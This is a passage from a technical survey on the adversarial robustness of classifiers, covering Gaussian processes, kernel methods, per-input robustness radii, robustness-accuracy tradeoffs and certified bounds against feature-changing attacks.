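Learning does not by itself make a Gaussian process vulnerable, because a trained one can still have a useful guarantee. In a 2019 paper, Smith and colleagues prove a bound, valid over the whole input domain, on confident misclassification by a trained Gaussian process classifier. All three people behind Theorem 1 also worked on that paper.

Measured robustness does not consistently fall with learning either. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) reports that robustness increased with more rounds of training the kernel's parameters. Yadav and colleagues found that a kernel machine that learns which features matter became less robust with more rounds of feature learning. They also suggest that fitting the training data almost exactly, as kernel ridge regression does, may not conflict with robustness. Theorem 1 predicts neither the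 increase nor the decrease in robustness.

### Do other learners leave the balls?

The argument applies unchanged to kernel ridge regression, whose predictions equal the Gaussian process mean when the regularization parameter λ is the noise variance. *Hierarchical Gaussian Processes for Survey Weighting* (2026) gives a short proof of this equality, and *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) explains that assuming noise has the same smoothing effect as λ. So a kernel ridge classifier with the same threshold would leave the balls in the same places, and the gaps in the argument apply to it too.

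Other linear smoothers behave differently. Consider the example with two +1 points again:

- A plain sum of similarities, without the K⁻¹ correction, gives 1.213 at the midpoint and 0.717 at the outer edge of each ball. It spills on both sides.
- A weighted average of the labels, with similarities as weights, gives exactly 1 everywhere. A threshold on this output rejects nothing, no matter how far the input is from the data.
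- An ordinary nearest-neighbour rule also answers everywhere, although only one training point determines each answer.

The nearest-neighbour rule shows that joint influence is not necessary for leaving the balls, and the Laplacian example showed that it is not sufficient. Theorem 1 adds nothing about a typical neural network, which has no balls and no threshold. Such a network answers every input, so it is already clear that it gives answers where a fixed-radius guarantee does not apply.

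#### Two truths that fit the same data

A stronger argument, similar to the midpoint example, does apply to other learners. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues consider inputs of n bits, where the attacker can flip one bit. The true class depends on either the first bit alone or the second bit alone, and the two bits are always equal in the data. The two rules therefore agree on every training example, so no amount of data can reveal which rule is true.

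An attacker who flips one of the two bits creates an input to which the rules assign different classes. Any class the classifier gives this input is wrong under one of the rules. Gourdeau and colleagues conclude that under at least one of them, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of all inputs. A classifier can have perfect accuracy on unaltered data and still fail in this way.

The argument extends to nearly every learning problem on bits. If the data can follow any distribution, no method can learn robustly from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with n, even with unlimited computing power. The only exceptions are problems with at most two candidate rules that disagree on every input. This result establishes what Theorem 1 was meant to show, that errors must exist, without depending on a particular kernel or proof of joint influence.

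The result from Gourdeau and colleagues has two limits. First, it assumes that the classifier always answers. A classifier with a reject option could refuse every input whose first two bits differ and never make a mistake in the example, just as the secure classifier refuses the midpoint. Second, the result allows for the worst possible distribution of data, and robust learning can be possible under more favorable ones. For example, if every combination of bits is equally likely, a learner can find a rule that requires several features together, such as counting an email as spam only if it contains all of certain words, and withstand an attacker who flips on the order of log n bits. If the number of bits the attacker can flip grows faster than log n, robust learning again needs too many examples.

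#### Which demand conflicts with learning

Gourdeau and colleagues also distinguish two demands a user could make of a classifier near an input. The constant-in-the-ball demand is that every nearby point get the original input's true class, while the exact-in-the-ball demand is that every nearby point get its own true class. A fixed-radius guarantee is of the constant kind. The two demands are identical within the secure classifier's balls, because every point there is assumed to have the same true class as the training point.

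Without that assumption, even a classifier that has learned the true rule perfectly can fail the constant demand. Suppose the true class depends on whether an odd number of certain bits are switched on. A classifier that follows this rule perfectly always meets the exact demand, but it fails the constant demand at every input because flipping any one of these bits changes the true class.

The gap widens as the radius grows. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) compares the two demands when the ball covers the entire input space. The best classifier under the exact demand is then the true rule itself, while the best under the constant demand gives every input the same class, so a fixed-radius guarantee does rule out learning at this extreme.

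## Why one radius does not fit all points

In practice, the ball covers only a small part of the input space. Researchers usually fix a radius r before training and expect the classifier to stay correct within r of every test input, not just around training points as in the secure classifier. They also expect it to answer every input.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, measure success by astuteness, the share of inputs that a classifier f labels correctly throughout a surrounding region. If U is the region around an input x with label y, then

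astuteness = P[f(x′) = y for every x′ in U]

In most experiments U is a ball with the same radius r for every input. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri argue that this shared radius is too large where the classes are close together and too small where they are far apart.

### Too large here, too small there

In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) illustrate the second problem with four equally likely inputs. On the left, (−1, 0.9) has class −1 and (−1, 1.1) has class +1, and the two are only 0.2 apart. On the right, (1, 0.9) has class −1 and (1, 2) has class +1, and they are 1.1 apart.

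| Radius | Best possible astuteness | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 100% | None |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 75% | One left-hand point is right but easy to flip |
| 0.2 to 0.55 | 75% | One left-hand point gets the wrong class |
| Above 0.55 | 50% | The right-hand points conflict too |

As the radius grows, overlap between the balls around points of different classes reduces robustness first. It reduces accuracy only once the radius exceeds the full distance between two such points, because each point then lies inside the other's ball.

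A radius below 0.1 avoids all of these problems, but it requires very little robustness on the right. The rule "+1 if the second feature is at least 1" has perfect astuteness at that radius, although its boundary passes only 0.1 from (1, 0.9). A boundary that rose to 1.45 on the right would be 0.55 from that point and have the same astuteness. Grosse and colleagues make the same trade-off when they give every ball the smallest radius that any training point allows.

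The harm from a badly chosen radius depends on how much data lies near the border. Chowdhury and Urner call the share of inputs within r of the border the margin rate. If the margin rate is at most 1%, the most accurate classifier comes within one percentage point of the best possible astuteness, and the most astute classifier comes within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy. If labels are also deterministic, the two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of inputs.

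Beyond that radius, the accuracy lost to robustness can jump. Suppose half of all inputs lie at 0 with class +1 and half at 2 with class −1. At a radius of 0.99, a classifier can be perfectly astute. At 1.01, no classifier can be astute at both points, so one that predicts +1 everywhere is as astute as any other, even though it misclassifies half of all inputs. Chowdhury and Urner prove that such jumps can occur even when there is a clear gap between the classes.

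### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which robustness reduces accuracy even with unlimited data. One feature equals the label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time. Each of d further features equals the label times a small number η, plus noise with variance 1. Each weak feature alone is almost useless, but with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

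An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can shift the expected average from +0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that relies on the average then almost always fails. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs therefore has at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

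The factor of 19 comes from two kinds of input that have the same distribution, attacked +1 inputs whose first feature is correct and unaltered −1 inputs whose first feature is wrong. The first kind makes up 95% of attacked +1 inputs, while the second makes up only 5% of unaltered −1 inputs. A classifier that labels these inputs +1 therefore gains 19 times as much accuracy under attack as it loses on unaltered data.

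The radius is again too large, because it lets the attacker move each weak feature by the full distance between the two class averages. Someone who knew only how the data are generated would have good reason to label the altered input −1. Whether the example applies to real tasks depends on how far apart their classes are.

#### Distances between real images

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* used these L∞ distances between classes in the earlier comparison with attack sizes, leaving out a few duplicate or very noisy images. The last column is half the smallest distance, which is the largest radius at which no balls of different classes overlap.

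| Data set | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

For Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet classes, the distance is 36 times the usual attack size, far outside the range of 3 to 7 times given earlier.

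If all inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class whose region is nearest is perfectly astute at radius r. An input moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so it is still classified correctly. In this case, a fixed radius need not reduce accuracy, provided that the collected images represent the complete classes.

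Trained networks do lose accuracy, even at radii well below the limits in the table. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network in the same study reached 93.8% accuracy and an adversarially trained one 83.5%. The adversarially trained network was 99.8% accurate on its training images, which means that much of its error on new images came from poor generalisation. On SVHN, adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised one robust network's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Without dropout, that network therefore still had room to become more robust without losing accuracy.

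*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers from 2018 to 2024 with ordinary ones. At the usual L∞ radius for CIFAR-10, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The most robust model was 93.6% accurate on unaltered images and 75.3% under attack, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5% on unaltered images. These gaps reflect current training methods, and robustness itself may require a much smaller loss of accuracy.

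#### How far the boundary has to move

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, bound the unavoidable loss of geometric accuracy for classifiers that can take any shape. They measure this loss as the distance between the boundary of the most astute classifier and that of the Bayes classifier, which gives every input its more probable class. As the radius r shrinks, the distance is at most a constant times r if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √r if it has corners.

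For example, on a line, let the density of +1 inputs near the border be proportional to 1 + 2x and that of −1 inputs to 1 − x. The Bayes boundary is at 0, where the two densities are equal. The most astute boundary b lies where the density of −1 inputs at b − r equals the density of +1 inputs at b + r, which gives b = −r/3. A radius of 0.1 moves the boundary by 0.033. The boundary moves because the two slopes differ in size, and it would stay at 0 if they were equal and opposite.

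This is consistent with the sudden jump in Chowdhury and Urner's result, because Morris and colleagues assume that data occur everywhere, including along the border, whereas the jump came from an empty gap between two points. Their limit concerns the position of the boundary, so the loss of accuracy depends on how many inputs lie in the strip the boundary crosses. For a finite sample, their result requires on the order of r^(−Cd) training points, where d is the number of features and C is between 1.5 and 3. For r = 0.1 and ten features, that is 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ points.

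### A region for each point

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri drop the shared radius. The Bayes classifier is defined only where data occur, so they extend it by giving every other input the class of the nearest place where data occur. They call the result the neighbourhood preserving Bayes optimal classifier.

Each input x then has its own region, V, containing every point that is closer to x than to any point where the other class is at least as probable. In the two-point example, with +1 at 0 and −1 at 2, the region of the +1 point is everything to the left of 1. It extends a distance of 1 towards the other class and without limit in the opposite direction, whereas a ball around the point would extend equally far both ways.

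Two theorems justify this choice of region:

- Theorem 4 says that the classifier's astuteness over the regions V equals the accuracy of the Bayes classifier. The reason is short. If x is a +1 input and x′ lies in its region, then x′ is closer to x than to any −1 data, so the nearest data to x′ are +1 and the classifier answers +1.
- Theorem 5 says that no classifier can match this accuracy while being astute over strictly larger regions at every input. It can still do better at some inputs. Moving the boundary in the two-point example from 1 to 1.5 gives the +1 point more room and the −1 point less.

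Together, the theorems show that accuracy and robustness do not conflict when the robustness required at each input is as much as the data allow there. This ideal requires full knowledge of the data distribution, so the practical question is which learning methods approach it.

#### Which methods converge to it

A method passes Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's test if its astuteness over regions slightly smaller than V approaches the Bayes classifier's accuracy as data accumulate. A number κ below 1 sets how much smaller the regions are, and the method must succeed for every such κ. With κ = 0.5, a point belongs to x's region only if it is less than half as far from x as from the other class. In the two-point example, the +1 point's region then runs from −2 to 0.67.

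The k-nearest-neighbour rule passes if k grows faster than log n and k/n shrinks to zero. It can fail if k grows no faster than log n, for example when inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an input x has label +1 with probability x. Growth just faster than log n is a much weaker requirement than the one Wang and colleagues set for a fixed radius.

Kernel classifiers that take a weighted average of the labels also pass, under conditions on the kernel and its lengthscale:

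1. Similarity must decrease with distance and have a finite total over the whole space.
2. The lengthscale must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the number of training points within one lengthscale keeps growing.
3. For any c above 1, similarity at distance cx must become negligible compared with similarity at x as x grows. The nearest data then decide the class even far from all data. A kernel that falls as 1/x³ violates this, because doubling the distance only ever divides the similarity by 8, and nine distant points can outvote one near one.
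4. At any fixed distance, similarity multiplied by n/log n must grow without limit.

The RBF kernel satisfies the first and third conditions, and it satisfies the fourth only if its lengthscale shrinks more slowly than 1/√(log n). Even at that limiting rate, increasing the training set from a thousand points to a million would shrink the lengthscale by a factor of only 1.4.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernels on overlapping circles of different sizes, with 20% of labels wrong. With an exponential kernel, astuteness approached the maximum of 80% for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but more slowly for larger regions. With a polynomial kernel, which violates the third condition, accuracy converged but astuteness did not. Each result is an average of three trials with 20 test points, which is enough to show this pattern but not to measure the speed of convergence.

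#### Do Gaussian processes qualify?

These results do not cover Gaussian processes. They require each training point to have a weight between 0 and 1 that does not depend on any label. In Gaussian process regression, the weights K⁻¹k∗ do not depend on the labels but can be negative, as the two-point example showed.

The Laplace approximation fails for a different reason. Its weights have the same signs as the labels, but their sizes vary with the hidden values f̂, which depend partly on the labels.

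A method that falls outside a theorem may still behave well. A Gaussian process trained on the four points of Chowdhury and Urner, with l = 1 and no noise, has a boundary about 0.1 from each left-hand point and 0.43 from (1, 0.9), where the ideal distance is 0.55. The margin at (1, 0.9) is more than four times the margins on the left, although no one chose a radius. Four points are too few to establish anything general, but they show that the joint influence of training points can produce usefully unequal margins, an effect that Theorem 1 of Grosse and colleagues does not account for.

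### Estimating the regions from training data

Chowdhury and Urner propose an adaptive robust loss, which also adjusts the region around each input but keeps it a ball. The loss counts an error if the classifier gets x wrong, or if its prediction changes anywhere inside the largest ball around x on which the extended Bayes classifier is constant. Requiring robustness in this sense does not increase the Bayes classifier's error.

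Nobody knows the Bayes classifier in practice, so they also give a version that needs only training data. Each training point's radius is its distance to the nearest training point of another class, multiplied by a constant c. If c is at most ½, balls around points of different classes never overlap, because each radius is at most half the distance between the two points. With c = ½, the four points get radii of 0.1, 0.1, 0.55 and 0.55.

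Chowdhury and Urner then fill each ball with extra training examples that carry the label of its centre. They prove that a one-nearest-neighbour classifier trained with these examples still becomes accurate as data accumulate, if each input has only one possible label.

The method prevents conflicts between training points but, like the secure classifier's shared radius, cannot guarantee that a ball contains only one true class. The nearest known example of another class may be farther away than the class itself, and is never closer, so sparse data make the radii too large.

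#### Directions as well as distances

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, make the permitted size of a change depend on its direction too. To calculate what they call projected displacement, they draw a line from an input to each of a set of training examples from other classes. They measure how far a change δ goes along each line, divide by half the distance to that example, and take the largest result. A value below 1 means that the altered input has gone less than halfway towards each of those examples.

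With straight-line distance, going less than halfway towards an example is the same as staying closer to the original input than to that example. The permitted region is therefore the region V of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, with training examples used in place of the true classes. Muthukumar and colleagues use 50 examples per class to save computation.

They also define an exact version that replaces half the distance to an example with the distance at which the true class first changes. Under this version the true labelling is always robust, because any change that reaches another class must cover at least that distance along its own direction and so has a value of 1 or more. Seeking robustness therefore cannot conflict with learning the true labelling, but computing the measure requires already knowing that labelling.

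Muthukumar and colleagues tested the approximate version on ImageNet photographs. They applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, compression and fog, at five strengths to 5,000 images. They compared these corruptions with changes that turn one photograph into another of a different class. Any single L∞ limit that excluded the class changes also excluded many harmless corruptions. A limit on projected displacement excluded the class changes and allowed most of the corruptions.

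Part of this success follows from geometry. Random noise in an image with 150,000 pixel values has only about 1/390 of its length along any one direction, so it rarely moves the image far towards any particular example. Replacing a whole photograph is also an easy class change to detect. A small edit that turns one object into another would be a much harder test of the measure.

Methods that produce a separate radius for every input are often still evaluated against a common one. A certificate is a proved bound on how far a trained model's output can change. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that a certificate may give the largest safe radius for each input, but that evaluators then check only whether that radius exceeds one they chose in advance.

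### When the true class changes inside the ball

A radius can be too large even when no two images in the data set conflict. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by altering images in ways that change their true class but leave the classifier's output the same. They call these images invariance-based adversarial examples. They are not evasions as defined earlier, because the true class changes, but the attacker still obtains a wrong answer.

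Tramèr and colleagues used an automatic method to alter images of handwritten digits. For each image, they searched for a similar one of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and other adjustments, then moved the original towards it as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class.

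| Largest change per pixel | Automated attacks that changed the class | Hand-made attacks that changed the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They gave the altered images to a model that was certified to keep the original label within a radius of 0.4 on 87% of test images. On the 100 automatically generated examples, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's on only 60% (63% in the detailed results). On the hand-made examples, its labels matched people's 12% of the time. The certificate was correct, but the label it guaranteed was wrong for many of these images.

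Among networks trained against L∞ attacks, those trained with larger radii agreed with people less often on the altered digits. One of these robust models agreed with people on only 8% of the automated examples at radius 0.4 whose class had changed, while an undefended network agreed on only 51%. The undefended network, however, failed completely against ordinary evasion attacks.

Half the smallest distance between MNIST classes is 0.369, so some conflict was to be expected at a radius of 0.4. But even at a radius of 0.3, about a fifth of the automated attacks changed the class. The distances between collected images therefore overstate how far an image can be altered before its class changes. MNIST consists of centred, straightened digits, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinite supply of them might not include the altered ones. A model can be accurate and robust on such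 data while ignoring the features that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

The MNIST radius in the table of distances was 0.1, and none of these attacks shows the class changing within so small a distance. The evidence that it can change within an ordinary radius comes from CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust network at the usual radius of 8/255, or 0.031, and fooled it on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled those images, and Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label.

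Most of the 727 images had become ambiguous. In 39% of them, at least two of the three people saw the same wrong class as the network, which suggests that the true class had changed in about 280 images, or 3% of the test set. This estimate is rough because all three people belonged to the research team, but it shows that even a radius less than a third of the apparent limit of 0.106 can be too large for some images. A perfect score in this test is therefore probably the wrong goal.

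#### Would a better distance solve the problem?

Tramèr and colleagues attribute the conflict to the distance measure. They call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Ordinary distances between images do not meet this condition. For example, replacing the main object in a photograph can change the image by the same L2 distance as adding faint noise to the whole picture.

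When the distance is misaligned, choosing a separate radius for each input cannot remove both kinds of error. Let ε∗ be the size of the smallest change that alters an input's true class. A classifier that is robust beyond ε∗ misclassifies the altered input, but one that is robust only up to ε∗ is unprotected against larger changes that preserve the true class.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, a classifier can keep one labelled example of each class and give every new input the class of the nearest example. This classifier is never wrong, because the nearest example always belongs to the input's own class. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 if two inputs get the same class and 1 otherwise.

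The lemma rules out less than it may seem to, because it defines alignment very strictly. Suppose two classes on a line meet at 1.3. An input at 1.2 is closer to 1.4, in the other class, than to 0, in its own. Straight-line distance therefore fails the definition, although a nearest-neighbour rule with enough data would easily solve this problem. The secure classifier's balls do not require an aligned distance either, only a radius at each training point small enough that the true class does not change within the ball.

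## Guarantees computed after training

A certificate is a limit on how far a trained classifier's output can move. It depends only on the classifier, so anyone with the kernel, its parameters and the training data can compute it. The user cannot compute whether a ball around a training point is safe, because that depends on where the true classes lie.

In the two-point example, the boundary is at 1, so an input at 0.5 keeps its label under any change smaller than 0.5. If the −1 training point were at 3 instead of 2, the boundary would be at 1.5, and the same input would keep its label under any change smaller than 1. Nobody chose either distance in advance. Theorem 1 of Grosse and colleagues concerns a guarantee about the true class, made before training, so these certificates do not contradict it.

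### Confident mistakes anywhere in the input space

Most certificates cover only the area around one known input. Smith and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every possible input. Such a guarantee cannot rule out all changes of label, because a tiny change can flip the label of an input next to the decision boundary. They therefore bound only confident misclassification, in which an attacker changes a confident output for one class into a confident output for the other. For example, a self-driving car should stop even if it is 55% sure that a light is green, so the dangerous attack is one that moves it from 99% sure of red to 99% sure of green.

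A fixed definition of "confident", such as a probability above 95%, would reward useless classifiers. Strong regularisation flattens the output until no input ever reaches 95%, and confident misclassification then becomes impossible by definition. Smith and colleagues instead compute the mean at every training point and take the 5th and 95th percentiles as thresholds, so the thresholds shrink along with the output. (They illustrate the problem with a logistic regression in which going from 5% to 95% supposedly takes a change of 2.94 in the hidden value. The correct figure is 5.89, but the slip does not affect their experiments, which use the percentiles.)

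This choice makes the guarantee narrower than it sounds. The two thresholds are set so that only a tenth of the training points lie beyond them. An attacker who starts from a more typical input, or who accepts an unconfident wrong answer, needs to move the input a shorter distance.

### How the whole-domain bound works

The attacker in this analysis can change a few features to any permitted value but must leave the rest alone, which is an attack measured in the L0 norm. The task is to find the smallest number of features that could carry the mean from one threshold to the other. The RBF kernel helps here because it splits into a product, with one factor for the feature that moves and another for all the features that stay put. The calculation goes as follows:

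1. Pick one feature and cut its range into slices.
2. For each training point and each slice, find the most that a move along this feature could raise the point's term αᵢk(xᵢ, x). The answer depends on whether the move starts in the slice, ends in it, crosses it or stays inside it.
3. For every run of neighbouring slices, add up each training point's contributions along the run. Call the total βᵢ.
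4. Find an upper limit on the sum of βᵢ times the similarity in the remaining features, whatever values those features have. The largest limit over all runs is the most that this feature can raise the mean.
5. Do the same for moves in the opposite direction and for every other feature. Sort the limits from largest to smallest and add them up until the total reaches the gap between the thresholds.

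The guarantee is the number of features added in the last step. The limits can be added together because each one holds from any starting input, including one the attacker has already altered.

The slices matter because the method treats every training point separately. If inputs must lie between the earlier pair of +1 points at 0 and 2, the mean rises only from 1 at either end to 1.068 in the middle, so no move can raise it by more than 0.068. Without slices, the method counts a move from 2 to 0 for the point at 0 and the opposite move for the point at 2. No single move can do both, and the resulting limit of 1.52 is more than 20 times too high. Two slices reduce it to 0.76, four to 0.49 and a hundred to 0.08, but computing time grows with the square of the number of slices.

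Step 4 is the hardest part when there are many features. When there are only a few, the algorithm evaluates the sum on a regular grid and takes the highest value. The true peak may lie between grid points, so the algorithm divides this value by exp(−s²d/(8l²)) to get an upper limit, where s is the grid spacing, d is the number of features in the grid and l is the lengthscale. With two features and a spacing of half a lengthscale, the limit is 6% above the highest grid value.

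A grid over dozens of features is infeasible, so the algorithm projects the training points onto the few directions in which they vary most. Projection never moves points farther apart and so never lowers their similarities, which means that a limit that holds after projection also holds before it. This argument works only if every weight is positive. The algorithm removes a negative weight by replacing it and a nearby positive one with a single positive bump that is at least as high everywhere as the two combined. Both steps keep the limit valid but make it looser.

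The bound also ignores the predictive variance. Smith and colleagues justify this by arguing that variance pulls every class probability towards one half and so makes changes in probability smaller. This holds for a switch between confident answers. An averaged probability above 95% requires a mean at least as high as it would without variance, and one below 5% requires a mean at least as low, so the attacker still has to move the mean at least as far. The argument fails for some other changes, because a change in variance alone can alter the probability. Two inputs with the same mean of 3 get probabilities of 0.95 and about 0.79 if their variances are 0 and 10.

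### What the bound proves in practice

The smallest example has three features and 200 training points in two clusters. With a lengthscale of 2, the classifier labelled 97 of 100 test points correctly, and the two thresholds were 3.97 apart. Smith and colleagues proved that changing any two features can move the mean by at most 3.94, only 0.03 less than that gap. An attacker must therefore change all three features to turn one confident answer into the other. They also tried a million random two-feature changes, and the largest shift in the mean was 3.49, so the true maximum lies between 3.49 and 3.94.

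A second artificial task had eight features and three clusters along a diagonal, which no straight boundary can separate. Logistic regression did no better than chance, while the Gaussian process was 96% accurate. The thresholds were 0.321 apart and changing one feature could move the mean by at most 0.220, so an attacker has to change at least two features. A brute-force search found a one-feature change that moved the mean by 0.144.

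On 8 × 8 images of handwritten 3s and 5s, with 100 training images, the Gaussian process classifier with a lengthscale of 2 was more than 80% accurate, and an attacker had to change at least three pixels to defeat it. Logistic regression was about 70% accurate, with a guarantee of two pixels. The accuracy advantage is doubtful, however, because Smith and colleagues report 84.5% for logistic regression in the introduction to the 2019 version, using the same digits, resolution and number of images.

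The guarantees are much larger for classifying full-size images of 0s and 1s, an easy task for which the classifier used 475 of the 784 pixels.

| Lengthscale | Accuracy (%) | Gap between thresholds | Pixels an attacker must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90.5 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 10.0 | 100 | 4.9 | 76 |
| 21.5 | 100 | 3.5 | 44 |
| 46.4 | 99.0 | 2.5 | 58 |

The guarantee changes with the lengthscale, unlike a radius fixed in advance, and the change is irregular. The last two classifiers have lengthscales of about 21.8 or longer, and 21.8 is the largest possible distance between two of these images, so these classifiers respond almost linearly.

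The data sets closest to real security problems gave weaker results:

- **Credit applications** (14 features): an attacker must change at least three features for the Gaussian process, compared with one for logistic regression.
- **Banknotes** (4 features): at least two for the Gaussian process at some lengthscales, compared with one for logistic regression. The shortest lengthscale gave both higher accuracy and a stronger guarantee than middling ones.
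- **Spam** (57 features): no protection for either classifier. One changed feature might be enough, although both were over 85% accurate.

A guarantee of one feature is worthless, since an attacker who changes nothing has not attacked.

#### More training points, weaker guarantees

Every training point adds a worst case to the sum, so the bound loosens as the training set grows. Smith and colleagues trained the classifiers in the table above on 1,000 images, but first condensed these into four inducing points, artificial training points placed so that a model built on them fits the data well. They varied the number of inducing points on the credit data, which had 400 training points.

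| Inducing points | Accuracy (%) | Gap between thresholds | Most that one feature can do | Features an attacker must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79 | 2.28 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 4 | 80 | 2.13 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 6 | 82 | 1.94 | 2.64 | 1 |
| 8 | 82 | 1.44 | 23.22 | 1 |
| 10 | 82 | 1.33 | 70.77 | 1 |

Raising accuracy by three points removed the guarantee entirely. To check whether the limit of 70.77, against a gap of 1.33, reflected a failure of the method, Smith and colleagues tested five million pairs of inputs that differed in one, two or three features. With six or more inducing points, they found single-feature changes that crossed the gap. These classifiers were vulnerable, so a tighter calculation would not have produced a guarantee either. With two inducing points, the search needed three changes to cross the gap, one more than the guarantee covered.

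The guarantee for four inducing points depended on how finely each feature was sliced. With one slice per feature, the limit on the change from a single feature was 2.48, above the gap of 2.13. Six slices lowered it to 2.08, just enough to prove that two features must change. A hundred slices gave the 1.88 in the table but raised the computing time from 49 seconds to 335. The guarantee covers only attacks that go all the way from one threshold to the other. If the thresholds are about equally far from zero, an attacker who starts at one of them and only wants to flip the label needs a change of about 1.07, and the calculation cannot rule out that a single feature is enough.

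Using fewer inducing points does not always improve the guarantee. When Smith and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, the guarantee reached two pixels only with 128 inducing points, the most they tried. They attribute this to the standard method of placing the points, which optimizes fit without accounting for robustness.

The guarantee also depends on the kernel. The Laplacian kernel does not split into a product, so Smith and colleagues approximated it with a sum of seven RBF kernels. On shrunken digit images, changing one pixel could move the RBF classifier's mean by at most 1.88, which is less than the gap of 2.44. For the Laplacian kernel, the limit was 5.74, which exceeds the gap of 3.18 and so guarantees nothing. The Laplacian kernel kept the earlier two-point classifier inside its balls, so staying inside the balls and having a small maximum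 change are separate properties.

#### Testing the bound with an attack

An attack gives an upper limit on the number of pixels an attacker must change, while the bound gives a lower limit. Smith and colleagues attacked a classifier for 0s and 1s whose lengthscale of 4 and kernel variance of 202 were fitted by maximum likelihood, as is usual. The ordinary saliency method tended to push images into regions far from the data, where the mean returns to zero. They kept its rule for choosing the pixel but searched all values of that pixel for the one that moved the mean most.

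Among 470 confidently classified test images, the attack succeeded on some by changing only five pixels. The proved lower bound for the same classifier was three, so the true minimum is three, four or five. The bound is therefore close to the true minimum, but changing a few pixels can still defeat the classifier. Its lengthscale of 4 lies between those of two rows in the digit table with guarantees of 15 and 76 pixels, so those larger guarantees depend heavily on the other settings.

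### Bounds on the class probability around one input

Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, analyze a region around one test input instead of the whole domain, which allows more precise guarantees. The region is usually a box in which each chosen feature can change by up to γ. They compute the lowest and highest class probability anywhere in the region. If the input has label +1 and the lowest probability of +1 in the region is above one half, no change within the region can flip the label.

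No general method finds these extremes exactly, so the algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on them. It first bounds the mean and the variance over the box by replacing each training point's similarity with simpler functions that lie just above and just below it. The sign of the weight determines which of the two functions it uses.

The second step turns these limits into probabilities. With the probit link, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one, the class probability is Φ(mean/√(1 + variance)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean in the box lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and the variance between 0.2 and 0.4, the probability lies between 0.69 (lowest mean, highest variance) and 0.82 (highest mean, lowest variance). Every input in the box therefore gets the label +1.

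Bounding the variance takes the most computation, because it requires solving optimisation problems that grow with the training set. A user who only wants to know whether the label can flip could skip this step when there are two classes, since the sign of the mean decides the class, but with three or more classes the variance can change which class is predicted.

#### Branch and bound

The first bounds are usually too loose, so the algorithm tightens them with a method called branch and bound. It splits the box in two, bounds each half, and keeps splitting the half that might still contain the lowest probability. The probability at any input in the box is an upper bound on this minimum. The algorithm stops when the upper and lower bounds on the minimum are within a chosen error ε of each other.

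The two +1 points at 0 and 2 show why splitting the region tightens the bound. Between 0.5 and 1.5, the mean never falls below 1.06. A crude bound uses the lowest similarity to each training point separately, although the two minimums occur at opposite ends of the region, and gives 0.57. Splitting the region in half raises the bound to 0.82, and splitting it into quarters raises the bound to 0.94. Blaas and colleagues prove that their bounds reach any chosen tolerance ε after finitely many splits. A user who stops early still has a valid but looser guarantee.

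The weakness of this method is the number of boxes it may have to check. Halving each feature's range once produces 1,024 boxes for ten features and about 10⁵⁹ for the 196 pixels of a 14 × 14 image. Pruning avoids most of them in easy cases, but the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of features that can change and, when there are more than two classes, with the number of classes too.

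On a laptop, with ε = 0.025 and 50 images of 3s and 8s, the average time stayed below 5 seconds for small numbers of pixels when each could change by up to 0.25, but rose to almost 250 seconds beyond seven pixels. When each pixel could change by up to 0.125, ten pixels took only a few seconds.

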